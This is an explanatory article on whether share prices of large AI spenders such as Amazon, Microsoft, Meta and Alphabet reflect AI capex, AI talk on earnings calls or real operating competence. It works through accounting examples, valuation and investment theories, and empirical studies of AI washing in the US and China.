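# Corporate AI investment and stock-market rewards: do share prices follow AI spending, operating results or competence?

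## What does it mean to say that markets reward AI spending rather than competence?

Corporate AI investment is the money companies spend on building and using artificial intelligence. Much of it comes from four American technology firms: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent). They mostly buy physical assets, chiefly data centres and the specialised chips inside them. Accountants call spending on such long-lived assets capital expenditure, or capex.

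Shares in these firms soared in the first years of the AI boom, and critics concluded that the stock market rewards firms for spending on AI and telling a good story about it, whether or not they use it well. Some investors hold a milder version of this view. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*, describe a "tacit agreement" under which firms could spend lavishly and the market would reward them, so long as revenue kept rising. Under that condition, investors were already judging firms at least partly by their results. The two reporters thought the agreement was breaking down by July 2026. One fund manager told them that investors used to treat capex as "the more the better" and now took the opposite view.

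The four firms spent $130.65 billion on capex in the first quarter of 2026 and planned to spend nearly $700 billion over the year, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*. By the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, had counted more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone and over $515 billion since January. The firms' plans for the full year then totaled $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a higher figure of $828 billion, which includes a fifth company,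 SpaceX, and uses the top of each firm's range.

### Three claims in one

The critics' complaint bundles together three statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Share prices respond to AI stories or AI spending more than to operating results, meaning what a firm earns from selling its products and services.
2. The firms that investors reward in this way are not especially well managed.
3. Reported profit overstates the firms' operating success, because it includes gains on stakes in other companies, such as the AI developer Anthropic.

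Any of these statements could be true without the others. If investors do chase spending, but the best-run firms happen to spend the most, then spending is a workable proxy for competence, and investors end up owning good companies without having judged competence directly. If gains on stakes really do inflate profit, but investors exclude them when valuing a share, then the profit figure overstates the firm's performance without inflating its share price. The full complaint, that the market richly rewards firms that are mediocre at AI, needs the first two statements to be true. The third would help to explain why the mediocrity went unnoticed.

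The first statement also raises a question about the direction of the price change. If a share falls on news of higher capex, the market has not rewarded the spending that day, but investors may still be paying more attention to the spending than to the operating results published alongside it. "Prices react to spending" and "prices rise with spending" are therefore different hypotheses, and the mood that Wittenstein and Vlastelica describe would count against only the second.

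### From revenue to free cash flow

Testing any of this requires some accounting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, compares an income statement to a set of stairs in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). The reader starts at the top with revenue, the total value of sales, and subtracts a cost at each step down to net income, the "bottom line".

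A hypothetical firm has revenue of 100 a year and running costs of 60, such as wages, electricity and rent. The remaining 40 is its operating income, the profit from the business itself before interest, investment gains and tax. The firm then pays 60 for AI chips that it expects to use for six years. Its cash falls by 60 at once, but accountants spread the cost over the chips' assumed useful life as a yearly charge called depreciation. Under the simplest method, straight-line depreciation, the charge is the same every year, here 60 ÷ 6 = 10. Operating income therefore drops from 40 to 30 and stays there for six years, unless the chips bring in new revenue or cut costs.

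Non-operating income is listed below operating income and includes interest and changes in the value of shares the firm holds in other companies. Suppose the invented firm owns part of a start-up, and the stake rises in value by 20 in the first year. The gain is unrealised because the firm hasn't sold the stake, but it still counts towards profit. The firm pays 20% tax on the total of operating and non-operating income in the same year, though in practice tax on an unrealised gain is usually not due until the sale. In the second year, the firm buys no chips and the value of the stake doesn't change.

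| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Running costs | −60 | −60 |
| Depreciation | −10 | −10 |
| **Operating income** | **30** | **30** |
| Non-operating income | +20 | 0 |
| Tax at 20% | −10 | −6 |
| **Net income** | **40** | **24** |
| Add back depreciation | +10 | +10 |
| Take out the unrealised gain | −20 | 0 |
| Cash from operations | 30 | 34 |
| Capex | −60 | 0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−30** | **34** |

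The lower half of the table converts profit into cash flow. Depreciation is added back because recording it took no cash out of the firm, and the gain is subtracted because it brought no cash in. Subtracting capex then gives free cash flow. The business performed identically in both years, yet net income fell by 40% and free cash flow went from deeply negative to comfortably positive. A journalist could accurately describe year two as a collapse in profit or a recovery in cash flow.

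Two of these lines depend on judgement, and one is the useful life. NYU Stern's *A Primer on Financial Statements* warns that accounting depreciation may bear little or no resemblance to the value an asset actually loses. If the invented firm's chips are worthless after four years, their true cost was 15 a year. The firm will have overstated its operating income by 5 in each of those years and will still have 20 to write off.

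The other is free cash flow itself, which has no official definition in American accounting rules. The National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) examined 238 cash-flow measures that 205 large companies published in early 2026. More than half made a single adjustment to cash from operations, usually subtracting capex as in the table. The rest also adjusted for items such as restructuring or lawsuits, and companies differed over whether leases and software count as capex. Free cash flow also leaves out promises to spend later. Alphabet's management, quoted by Fitzgerald, put the company's future purchase commitments at $924 billion at the end of September 2026.

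In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion while its net income fell 24% to $26.5 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the fall largely to a swing from gains to losses on shares in other companies. Such stakes can lower profit as well as raise it, and in that quarter net income understated how well the business was doing. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports $42.3 billion of cash from operations and $51.4 billion of capital expenditure, which left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion.

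Depreciation in that quarter was only $8.4 billion, about a sixth of capex. The rest of the spending will reduce operating income later. Alphabet said that roughly 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years. If nearly all the capex was for technical infrastructure, the servers and networking equipment bought in that one quarter will reduce operating income by more than $5 billion a year into the early 2030s. Operating income today is therefore a rather poor measure of whether the latest spending was wise.

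### What a share price measures

Accounts describe the recent past, as the NYU Stern primer points out, while anyone valuing a company has to look forward. In the standard theory, a company is worth all the cash it will generate for its owners in future, with each year's cash discounted to today. Discounting reflects the fact that later and riskier money is worth less than money in hand. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 110 due in a year is worth 100 now. In general:

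value today = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the cash that investors expect in the first year, C₂ the cash in the second, and r is the discount rate.

Suppose investors expect the chips in the earlier example, which cost 60, to bring in an extra 20 of cash a year for six years. Ignoring tax, that cash is worth about 87 today at a 10% discount rate, so the firm's value should rise by about 27 on the day it announces the purchase, before the chips are in use. If investors expect only 10 a year, the cash is worth about 44 and the firm's value should fall by about 16. The break-even point is close to 14 a year. An extra 10 a year would exactly cover the depreciation, so operating income would not fall even though the investment reduced the firm's value.

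The size of the purchase is the same in every case, and only the forecast changes. A share price can therefore jump on spending news, before there are any results, either because sensible investors expect the spending to pay off or because investors are gullible, and the jump alone doesn't show which.

Researchers often summarise such expectations with Tobin's Q, which is a firm's market value divided by the value of its assets. A firm with assets of 100 and a market value of 300 has a Q of 3, so investors are paying for much that is not on the books. The extra value might reflect skilled management, a near-monopoly or over-optimism. Some of it comes from accounting rules. Patents that a firm develops through its own research do not appear on its balance sheet, according to the NYU Stern primer, so a research-heavy firm gets a higher Q even without enthusiasm from investors. A high Q after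 heavy AI investment shows that investors expect something from that investment, though they may be wrong.

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to a particular piece of news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard account. The researcher picks an event, such as a company announcing an AI investment, and identifies the date on which investors learned of it. The researcher then estimates how the share normally moves with the market, typically using data from the 120 or so trading days before the event, and uses that relationship to predict what the share would have returned on the day without the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

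Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day of the announcement, the market falls by 1% and the share rises by 2%. The predicted return was −1.2%, so the abnormal return is 3.2%. For a single company that may mean nothing, because a share whose daily return typically differs from the prediction by 2% will sometimes differ by 3.2% by chance. Averaging over 100 unrelated announcements reduces the typical error to about 0.2%, so even an average reaction of 1% stands out clearly. A study of many firms is therefore stronger evidence than a large one-day move in one firm's shares.

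The method requires isolating the event from other news, which is the key to the whole approach according to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame. This is difficult with large technology firms because they tend to publish their capex plans, operating income, cash flow and gains or losses on stakes in other companies on the same afternoon, so a single price movement reflects all of them. Markets also react only to surprises, so a huge capex budget that everyone expected may produce no abnormal return.

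The benchmark is also a problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a handful of technology companies make up an outsized share of the main American index. When worry about AI spending drags down the whole market, an event study subtracts much of that effect as a general market movement. On October 30, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, partly over AI spending and partly over a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. An event study of any one big spender on that day would miss part of the reaction to its AI spending.

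The third and more fundamental weakness is that event studies assume investors are rational. MacKinlay states openly that price changes measure the effect of an event on a firm's value "given rationality in the marketplace", but whether investors are judging AI spending rationally is the question in dispute. An event study can show that investors liked an announcement, but finding out whether they were right requires following the firms for years to see what the investment earned.

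### Operational AI competence

Operational AI competence is a firm's ability to turn AI spending into better products, lower costs or higher operating income. If two firms each spend 60 on chips, and one uses them to bring in an extra 20 a year while the other brings in an extra 5, the first is far more competent. Yet their capex is identical, and their AI talk, meaning how their managers describe that spending to investors, may be identical too.

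A third firm might buy no chips but own a tenth of an excellent AI start-up, and its net income could be higher than that of either of the others. Choosing that start-up early may have taken skill as an investor, but that doesn't show whether the firm can run a data centre or use AI to improve a search engine.

Operating income is the best single indicator of this competence, but it is imperfect. Depreciation begins when equipment goes into use, and customers may take longer to arrive, so a capable firm's results can look poor for a while. Booms can also hide incompetence, because buyers short of computing power will take whatever is on offer. Another difficulty is that running a business and owning a stake can be hard to separate. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also does business with it, but told Roytburg that the two relationships were separate. The accounts do treat them separately,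 since Anthropic's payments for computing count towards Amazon's operating income and a rise in the value of the stake does not. But when a customer's money came partly from the seller, its purchases are weaker evidence of the seller's competence than an unrelated customer's would be.

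## Can a high share price be justified before AI spending pays off?

A high share price can be justified years before a firm's AI spending earns anything if investors can reasonably expect enough cash later. How much is enough depends on what the assets cost, how long they last and the discount rate (or required return), which is what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

### What $200 billion has to earn

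Suppose a firm spends $200 billion on equipment that lasts six years, and investors require 9% a year. Ignoring tax, and assuming the same amount of cash arrives at the end of each year, one dollar a year for six years is worth this much today:

(1 − 1/1.09⁶) ÷ 0.09 ≈ $4.49

The equipment must therefore bring in about $44.6 billion a year (200 ÷ 4.49), after running costs, to break even. If it brings in $30 billion a year, the project is worth about $135 billion, or about $65 billion less than it cost.

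At $40 billion a year, the equipment would more than cover its yearly depreciation of $33.3 billion, but as in the earlier chip example, the project would still lose about $21 billion in value. If the equipment is obsolete after four years, the break-even figure rises to about $62 billion a year.

Cash needn't arrive evenly. A project that brings in $10 billion in its first year, then $20, $40, $60, $80 and $82 billion over the next five, also just about breaks even. But it would lower operating income by $23 billion in the first year and $13 billion in the second, and its accounts for those years would look much like those of a project that would never pay off.

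### The option to expand

A project that loses money by itself may still be worth doing if it opens the way to a better one. Take the version that brings in $30 billion a year and destroys $65 billion. Imagine that running it teaches the firm how to serve AI customers, and that there is a one-in-five chance of enormous demand in two years' time. The firm could then spend another $400 billion on assets worth $900 billion, a gain of $500 billion. If demand disappoints, it doesn't expand. At the same 9% discount rate, the option is worth 0.2 × 500 ÷ 1.09², or about $84 billion today, and the whole plan adds about $19 billion. (A careful valuer would probably use a higher rate, since the option is riskier than the original project.)

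Uncertainty makes such an option more valuable, because the firm can take the good outcomes and abandon the bad ones. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) makes this point about new technologies in general. In its model, it is best to start experimenting with an unproven technology immediately but only on a small scale, because adopting it across the whole economy straight away is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it.

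That model also assumes that experiments are free. A budget of $200 billion a year is a large expense, so the option argument justifies early AI pilots better than it justifies the spending plans of 2026. The argument also fails if rivals who skipped the first project could expand just as easily.

### Uncertainty first lifts prices, then lowers them

Uncertainty can raise a share price even when the firm has no option to expand. If a firm's cash flow grows by 10% a year for ten years, it reaches 2.6 times its starting level. If the growth rate is instead equally likely to be 0% or 20% a year for the whole decade, the average rate is still 10%, but the expected cash flow after ten years is 3.6 times the starting level, because compounding adds more in the good case than it takes away in the bad one. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) credit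 an earlier Pástor and Veronesi paper with showing that this effect can produce high valuations without irrationality.

The 2009 model goes further and tries to explain a boom and a crash in a technology that succeeds. It has a large old economy and a tiny new one that uses the new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would raise productivity, so investors learn by watching the new firms. On a fixed date, the old economy adopts the technology if the estimated gain is large enough to cover the cost of conversion and the risk. Prices then move as follows:

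1. At first, adoption is unlikely and the technology matters only to a few small firms. Investors can dilute that risk by owning many other shares, so they don't demand a higher return for it.
2. The new firms do well. Investors expect more cash from them, and their shares soar.
3. The same good results make adoption across the economy more likely. The technology's success or failure would then affect almost everyone's wealth, and owning other shares no longer gives much protection. Investors start to demand a higher return.
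4. Close to adoption, the higher discount rate outweighs the extra cash, and prices fall on good news.

Good news can lower a share's value if it also raises the discount rate enough. For example, a share that pays 10 a year forever is worth 125 at a discount rate of 8%. If good news raises the annual payment to 12 but also raises the discount rate to 12%, the share is worth 100.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of such an economy, and the technology was adopted in only about 2% of them. In those histories, the new firms' shares typically boomed and then crashed. Investors could not have predicted the crash, because nobody knows during a boom whether the technology will be adopted. Across all 50,000 histories, investors on average earned the return they had expected. Pástor and Veronesi see a similar pattern in the internet boom. The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and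 March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. The index's sensitivity to movements in the rest of the market doubled between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts.

The model has been influential, and the paper won the research foundation FARFE's Stephen A. Ross Prize in 2025. But Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that the crash depends on the model's fixed date for the adoption decision. Just before a one-time decision, a little good news can change the choice from never adopting to adopting immediately, so risk jumps. If firms can adopt at any time, risk builds gradually and prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had also tried flexible timing, but reported only the ratio of market value to book value, which falls because book value grows faster than the share price. Gutierrez and Ready could restore the crash only with assumptions they consider implausible.

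The model also fits history poorly. In the model, prices fall while profits are still improving, but in the dot-com crash profits fell too. From October 2022 to December 2025, AI shares and the profitability of AI firms rose together. Both patterns fit the simpler theory of expected cash, in which prices rise and fall with profit prospects. Pástor and Veronesi's explanation of the crash therefore looks weak, but their warning about hindsight doesn't depend on the fixed date.

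### The productivity J-curve

Early results can also look worse than they are because accountants and statisticians miss part of what firms are building. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) studies general-purpose technologies, such as computers, which are useful across the whole economy. To benefit from one, firms have to retrain staff, write software and reorganise work. National accounts record the cost of this effort but miss much of the lasting asset it creates, so they understate productivity growth in the early years. They overstate it later, when the unrecorded assets produce benefits. On a graph, the dip and climb look like a letter J.

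At the end of 2017, the level of US productivity was 15.9% above the official figure after adjustment for unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software. AI contributed little at that time, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues called its effects "small but growing" in the 2018 working paper.

A single firm can go through the same dip. Say it pays engineers 12 to build an AI system that will bring in 4 a year for five years, and its accountants charge the whole 12 at once. The system lowers operating income by 12 in the first year, then adds 4 in each of the next five, with no depreciation to deduct. At a 9% discount rate, those five years of income are worth nearly 16, more than the system cost, so an investor who judged the firm on its first-year profit would undervalue it.

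This defence covers only part of the AI boom, because most of the big firms' capex goes on chips and buildings, which accountants do record as assets. Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee higher profit. Pástor and Veronesi point out that new technology tends to benefit workers and consumers more than producers in the long run. And a firm that wastes the 12 has the same dip, so weak early results are not evidence that a J-curve is under way.

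### Managers who serve the current share price

Other economists have studied how managers behave when they care about today's share price as well as the firm's long-run value. In *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, Stein (1988) assumes that shareholders are imperfectly informed. If they mistake a temporary dip in profit for a lasting one, the share price falls too low and a buyer may take over the firm for less than it is worth. Managers who fear this will boost current profit, even if doing so reduces the firm's long-run value.

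The surprising part came a year later. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows that managers can behave this way even if investors price shares correctly. Investors use current earnings to forecast future ones. A manager can raise current earnings by skipping a worthwhile investment that outsiders can't see, such as better customer service. Investors expect this and discount the reported figure. But a manager who stopped doing it would face the same discount with lower earnings, so everyone carries on. In simplified notation, Stein's result is:

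1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + s·w/r)

Here h is the lowest return at which the manager will make a hidden investment, r is the return investors require, s is the fraction of his shares the manager will soon sell, and w is the weight investors give to the latest earnings in their forecasts. If he plans to sell nothing, h equals r and he invests the right amount. With r at 9%, s at 5% and w at 0.2, h is about 27%, so he would turn down an investment returning 20% even though investors require only 9%.

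Later studies support the idea that short-term pressure reduces investment. Edmans, Lewellen and Fang (2017) found that chief executives cut long-term investment when they would soon be free to sell shares they had received as pay. Terry (2022) concludes that short-term pressure on managers reduces research spending and slows US growth.

These models predict too little investment, which doesn't seem to fit the AI boom, but the prediction depends on what investors can see. In Stein's model, managers cut the investment that investors can't see, and he expects spending on plant and equipment to be the least likely to suffer. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment...*, show that the bias reverses when investors can see how much a firm invests but not how productive the investment is. Firms with the best opportunities have reason to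 spend the most, so investors treat high spending as a good sign, and managers overspend to send that signal. This model is probably the closest of these to AI capex, since technology firms publish the amount they spend every quarter and say much less about the return. Investors can allow for the overspending when they value the shares, so a firm can spend wastefully even when its shares are correctly priced.

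Stein also explains why a price rise on investment news doesn't show that managers invest the right amount. If managers accept only projects that return at least 27%, each project they announce is excellent news, even if they have turned down many good projects with lower returns.

### Catering to investors who overpay

Catering theory drops the assumption that prices are right. If investors overvalue AI projects, a manager can lift the share price by launching more of them, including some that destroy value, and shareholders who sell in time will profit. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, work out how far a manager would go. He invests until the last dollar adds only 1/γ dollars of true value, where:

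γ = 1 + m·q/(q + p)

Here m is the overpricing, q is the rate at which shareholders sell, and p is the rate at which the price returns to true value. If a share is 30% overpriced (m = 0.3), the error fades over about two years (p = 0.5), and shareholders sell after about one year (q = 1), then γ is 1.2 and the manager will accept a project that adds only 83 cents of value for each dollar spent. If shareholders typically stay for ten years (q = 0.1), the project must add at least 95 cents.

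Polk and Sapienza tested the theory on US firms from 1963 to 2000, using discretionary accruals as a sign of overpricing. These are the part of reported profit that neither cash nor the firm's normal accounting pattern explains. Earlier research had found that shares in firms with high discretionary accruals tend to do badly later. After controlling for Tobin's Q and cash flow, a firm whose discretionary accruals were one standard deviation higher invested more, by about 7% of the average investment rate. Firms that issued no new shares showed a similar pattern, so the extra investment wasn't simply money raised from overoptimistic investors.

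The 20% of firms with the most abnormal investment then returned 0.45 percentage points a month less than the 20% with the least, after adjustment for standard risk factors. In May 1999, during the dot-com boom, the predicted gap was almost three times as wide.

The same pattern can also be explained rationally. When investors require a lower return, more projects are worth doing, so firms invest more and their shares later return less. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2007), in *The Accrual Anomaly*, report evidence that accruals work this way. Polk and Sapienza admit they can't rule this explanation out. But they find that high investment predicts low returns mainly among research-heavy firms and firms whose shares change hands quickly. Catering should be strongest in those firms, and it is hard to see why cheap capital would matter mostly there. Alti and Tetlock, in *Biased Beliefs, Asset Prices,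 and Investment*, also find that a model with overconfidence and trend-chasing matches the data on returns and investment, while versions without either bias do not. Catering probably happens, but a test that ends in 2000 can't establish that it drives AI budgets.

### Stories, and the sceptics who bet against them

Catering and overinvestment don't explain why investors become too optimistic. *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2017) offers an explanation from epidemiology, in which a story spreads as long as people pass it on faster than others lose interest, whether or not it is true. A story about AI transforming every business could raise share prices just by attracting buyers, and prices would weaken when it stopped reaching new people.

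Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry measured the narratives that firms adopt. Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of narratives* (2024) quotes their finding that firms expand after adopting optimistic narratives, although those narratives don't predict how the firms will later perform. In their model, narratives account for 32% of the fall in output in the early 2000s recession. This is evidence that narratives affect corporate spending, but not direct evidence that they affect share prices.

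Professional investors may fail to correct such errors, even though they should be able to profit from doing so. The usual bet against an overpriced share is to sell it short, which means borrowing the share and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explain in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that such bets are risky and that the few specialists who make them mostly use other people's money.

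A fund might sell a share short at 100 when it is worth only 60, with 50 of its clients' money behind the bet. If enthusiasm pushes the price to 150, the fund loses all 50 and has to buy the share back, which pushes the price up further. The fund goes bust even though it was right about the share's value. Sceptics may therefore be least able to correct a price when it is furthest from the share's real value.

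### Why a later fall doesn't prove the price was irrational

A crash would not by itself prove the sceptics right. In the earlier option example, there was a four-in-five chance that demand would disappoint. The option, worth $84 billion at the outset, would then be worth nothing and the share price would fall, even though investors had valued the option correctly. A fall was the most likely outcome, but the small chance of a very large gain justified the price.

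Prices can also fall because investors start to require a higher return or change their priorities. Aghion and Stein (2008) describe a stock market in which investors shift their emphasis between growth and profit margins. Such a shift could lower the share price of a firm that had invested for growth, even if its prospects were unchanged.

A fall in share prices that investors could have predicted, repeated across many independent cases, would be better evidence of irrationality. Polk and Sapienza found a pattern like this. Even then, researchers have to assume what return was fair for the risk, and a wrong assumption can look like mispricing. The four big AI spenders are a particularly poor test because they have all made much the same bet. If their shares crash together, that is closer to one observation than to four. A long rise in their shares would be equally weak evidence about whether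 investors had been sensible.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have tested how share prices respond to AI talk and to real AI investment. The table shows the pattern expected under each explanation. A "normal" later return is the return investors required for taking the risk, averaged over many firms.

| Explanation | Short-run return on spending news | Later return | Later operating results |
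|---|---|---|---|
| Expected future cash | Up or down, depending on the forecast | Normal | Where the price rose, usually good enough to cover the required return |
| Option to expand | Up, especially when uncertainty is high | Normal on average, with many losses and a few huge gains | Poor at most firms, excellent at a few |
| Pástor and Veronesi's model | Up early on; down near adoption, even on good news | Normal across all new technologies, but a late fall in those that succeed | Still improving while prices fall |
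| Productivity J-curve | Up if investors look past the accounts | Normal, or high if investors had missed the hidden assets | Weak at first, then strong |
| Hidden investment (Stein) | Up, because announced projects have cleared a high hurdle | Normal | Good on announced projects, but weaker overall because of hidden cuts |
| Visible investment (Bebchuk and Stole) | Up when spending is higher than expected | Normal | Too low to justify the extra spending |
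| Catering | Up | Below normal | Too low to justify the extra spending |
| Narratives, with limits on short selling | Up while the story spreads | Below normal, but with unpredictable timing | Unrelated to the story |

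## Do investors reward companies for talking about AI?

American investors seem to reward companies for talking about AI, but the typical gain is a fraction of one percent and may not last. Most of the evidence comes from earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls on which managers present results to shareholders and analysts. Because these calls have exact dates, researchers can compare what managers said with how the share price and the firm performed afterwards.

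### Talk and hiring at 721 firms

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing AI investment or ability. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) looks for it by comparing managers' statements about AI with the jobs that employees listed on their résumés. The data cover 721 listed American firms from 2016 to mid-2024, with 20,135 quarterly observations. Every firm in the sample mentioned AI on at least one call. Li left out information and technology firms because the study concerns businesses that use AI, and technology firms may be selling it instead. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet.

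Li measured AI talk in three steps:

1. For each year, a language-processing program picked the 100 terms that managers used most similarly to "AI".
2. ChatGPT classified the passages of managers' prepared remarks that contained those terms. Li kept only passages about the firm's own AI work, dropping vague mentions and outsourced projects.
3. The talk score is the frequency of the remaining terms relative to the length of the call, with extra weight on terms closest in meaning to "AI".

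The measure of AI walk, meaning real AI investment, is the share of a firm's jobs whose descriptions contain AI terms. This share averages about 0.4%. Firms with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, which suggests that the measure reflects real investment. More AI talk did not lead to more patents.

Firms that talk more about AI tend to employ more AI staff later, but mainly because large, well-funded firms do more of both. When Li compared each firm with itself over time, unusually heavy AI talk in one quarter did not predict more AI jobs at any point in the next two years. The estimates are precise enough to make an increase of even 0.02 percentage points of the workforce unlikely. In the same kind of comparison, talk predicted hiring before 2019 but no longer does.

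A firm that talks about AI without hiring isn't necessarily exaggerating, since it might retrain existing staff. The July 2025 draft was also a weak test because it kept only statements about current AI investment, and a firm describing a team it already has may not need to hire. A newer version, which Li presented as a conference poster in 2026, measures plans instead. This is a fairer test because hiring should follow a plan, but talk still didn't predict hiring.

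The poster also counts 246 "incidents" in which a firm talked about its AI plans and then did no AI hiring for two years. They were most common in manufacturing and among smaller firms. That is about one incident for every three firms over six and a half years, so blatant AI washing seems to have been fairly uncommon. But the count stops in mid-2022 to allow for two years of follow-up, so it misses everything managers have said since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

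### What the share prices did

The two versions of the study differ considerably on returns. The table shows the abnormal return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in talk or walk.

| | July 2025 draft | 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI talk | Current in-house investment | Plans for in-house development |
| Talk: three days around results | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| Talk: 360 days (draft) or 12 months (poster) | +1.4%, or about −1.2% if no AI hiring followed | −1.9% |
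| Walk: three days around results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Walk: 360 days (draft) or 12 months (poster) | +25% | +9.3% |

The draft's text gives the three-day effect as 0.25 "basis point", which would be only 0.0025%. This is almost certainly a mistake for 0.25%, since the poster gives 0.2%.

Even a 0.2% gain is small for such a large increase in AI talk. In at least three-quarters of the draft's firm-quarters, managers said nothing about AI that met Li's criteria, and a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk would move a silent firm into the top 5%. For a firm worth $10 billion, a 0.2% gain would be about $20 million. In the same regression, a one-standard-deviation improvement in profit relative to expectations went with a gain of about 1%, roughly four times the gain for AI talk.

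The long-run figures are less reliable. The estimated return to walk fell by almost two-thirds between versions of the paper, and the return to talk after a year changed from weakly positive to negative. One standard deviation of walk is about 1.2 percentage points of the workforce, or three times the average level, which would be a very large change for most firms.

The draft's finding that empty talk is eventually punished also relies on hindsight. Li identified empty talk by checking whether the firm hired AI staff over the following year, which investors couldn't have known at the time. Suppose a firm announces an AI project in good faith, then loses its biggest customer and freezes hiring. Its shares fall, so it looks like a firm punished for empty talk. The poster's −1.9% would be better evidence of overpricing if it applies to all AI talk, as the wording suggests.

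Professional investors may be harder to impress. Li identified 98 fund portfolios that specialise in AI shares and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in walk went with 0.28 more of these funds owning the firm's shares. For talk, the figure was only 0.05, and even that disappeared when no hiring followed. (The hindsight problem applies here too.)

### Pay and share sales

Stein's models imply that managers will favour the current share price when they have more to gain from it. Li tested this using delta, the change in a chief executive's wealth when the firm's share price rises by 1%. After the release of ChatGPT, AI talk rose by almost 0.9 standard deviations more at firms in the top fifth for delta than in the bottom fifth, but AI hiring did not rise significantly more. The two groups had shown no clear difference in trend over the previous year.

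This fits the idea that managers talk up AI when their own wealth depends on it. But delta is measured in dollars, so it is highest for executives with large holdings, often at large companies. Although Li controls for company size, these companies could still have had more reason to discuss generative AI.

Share offerings provide a sharper test, because a firm about to sell new shares gains directly from even a brief price rise. Li found that AI talk jumped on calls held within a week before an offering, without any matching increase in AI staff. The market's reward for AI talk was also about seven times larger than usual. If firms mentioned AI because they were raising money for AI projects, one would expect some hiring too.

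### Buzzwords and technical detail

*Research in Commotion* (Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, seems at first to contradict Li. It studied 4,589 listed firms, including technology firms, and compared two measures of AI talk. The first counts the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The second measures how closely a call resembles computer science research. A language model converts each passage of the call, and each abstract from a set of highly cited papers from the previous three years, into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The firm's score is the average similarity between the passages and the abstracts.

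The first measure rises when a manager says "we are excited about artificial intelligence", and the second rises when one explains how the company trained a speech-recognition model, even without using either phrase.

The buzzword count had no significant effect on share prices. A one-standard-deviation increase in the research-based score was associated with a one-day abnormal return of 0.24%. The effect was still detectable after 30 days but not after 60 or 90. Tobin's Q also grew faster in the year of the discussion and the year after, but not later.

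These results mostly agree with Li's. Li's measure keeps only statements about a firm's own AI work, so it isn't a buzzword count either. Both studies find that fairly specific AI talk raises the share price by 0.2–0.25% within a few days, and Soto also finds that investors ignore bare mentions. The consulting firm Keystone cites similar research on annual reports, which found positive abnormal returns for firms that disclosed substantive AI activity for the first time.

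Soto and Li disagree about whether specific talk is trustworthy. Soto treats it as a sign of real research and development, which the spending data partly support. Capex growth rose by about one percentage point in the quarter after an increase in the score and stayed higher for about a year. But Soto found no effect on productivity or employment over the following three years, and Li found no extra AI hiring. Both studies could be right if firms are buying equipment without adding staff. Soto's sample also includes companies that sell AI, whose technical explanations may be real news about their products.

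A well-briefed manager can sound like a research paper even if the company does no research, and the score also picks up other technical subjects. One of Soto's examples from 2015 is a drug company, Merrimack Pharmaceuticals, describing a computing-heavy approach to cancer biology. The fading return also makes it harder to believe that investors were responding to lasting value. Their enthusiasm may have worn off, though prices move so much over three months that a small permanent gain might be undetectable.

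### A larger effect in China

The reward for AI talk looks bigger in China. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) studied about 2,300 listed Chinese firms outside finance and information technology from 2018 to mid-2025. It multiplied the frequency of AI terms in company documents by an exaggeration score from Qwen-VL, an AI model that reads text and images. A generic robot picture beside grand claims about AI would score high, while a diagram of a working system with performance figures would score low.

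A one-standard-deviation increase in this index was associated with an abnormal return of about 1.2% in the week around the firm's results, roughly five times the American figure. After 180 days, the index had no clear association with returns for most firms. But among firms that Wen and Guo classed as AI washers, the same increase was associated with a return more than 7 percentage points lower. Funds that trade frequently bought shares in response to the hype, while long-term funds reduced their holdings in washers.

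These figures are less reliable than they look. Qwen-VL's scores matched human ratings quite well on 500 documents (a correlation of 0.81), but the index of "real" AI investment barely measures AI. It combines the quality of a firm's patents, its spending on intangible assets such as software and the share of its pay that goes to research staff. A firm that invests heavily in battery research would score well, and one that successfully uses AI bought from a supplier might not. Wen and Guo also say that the gain lasts three to six months and the losses come after six to twelve, but their main tests cover only the week around results and the first 180 days.

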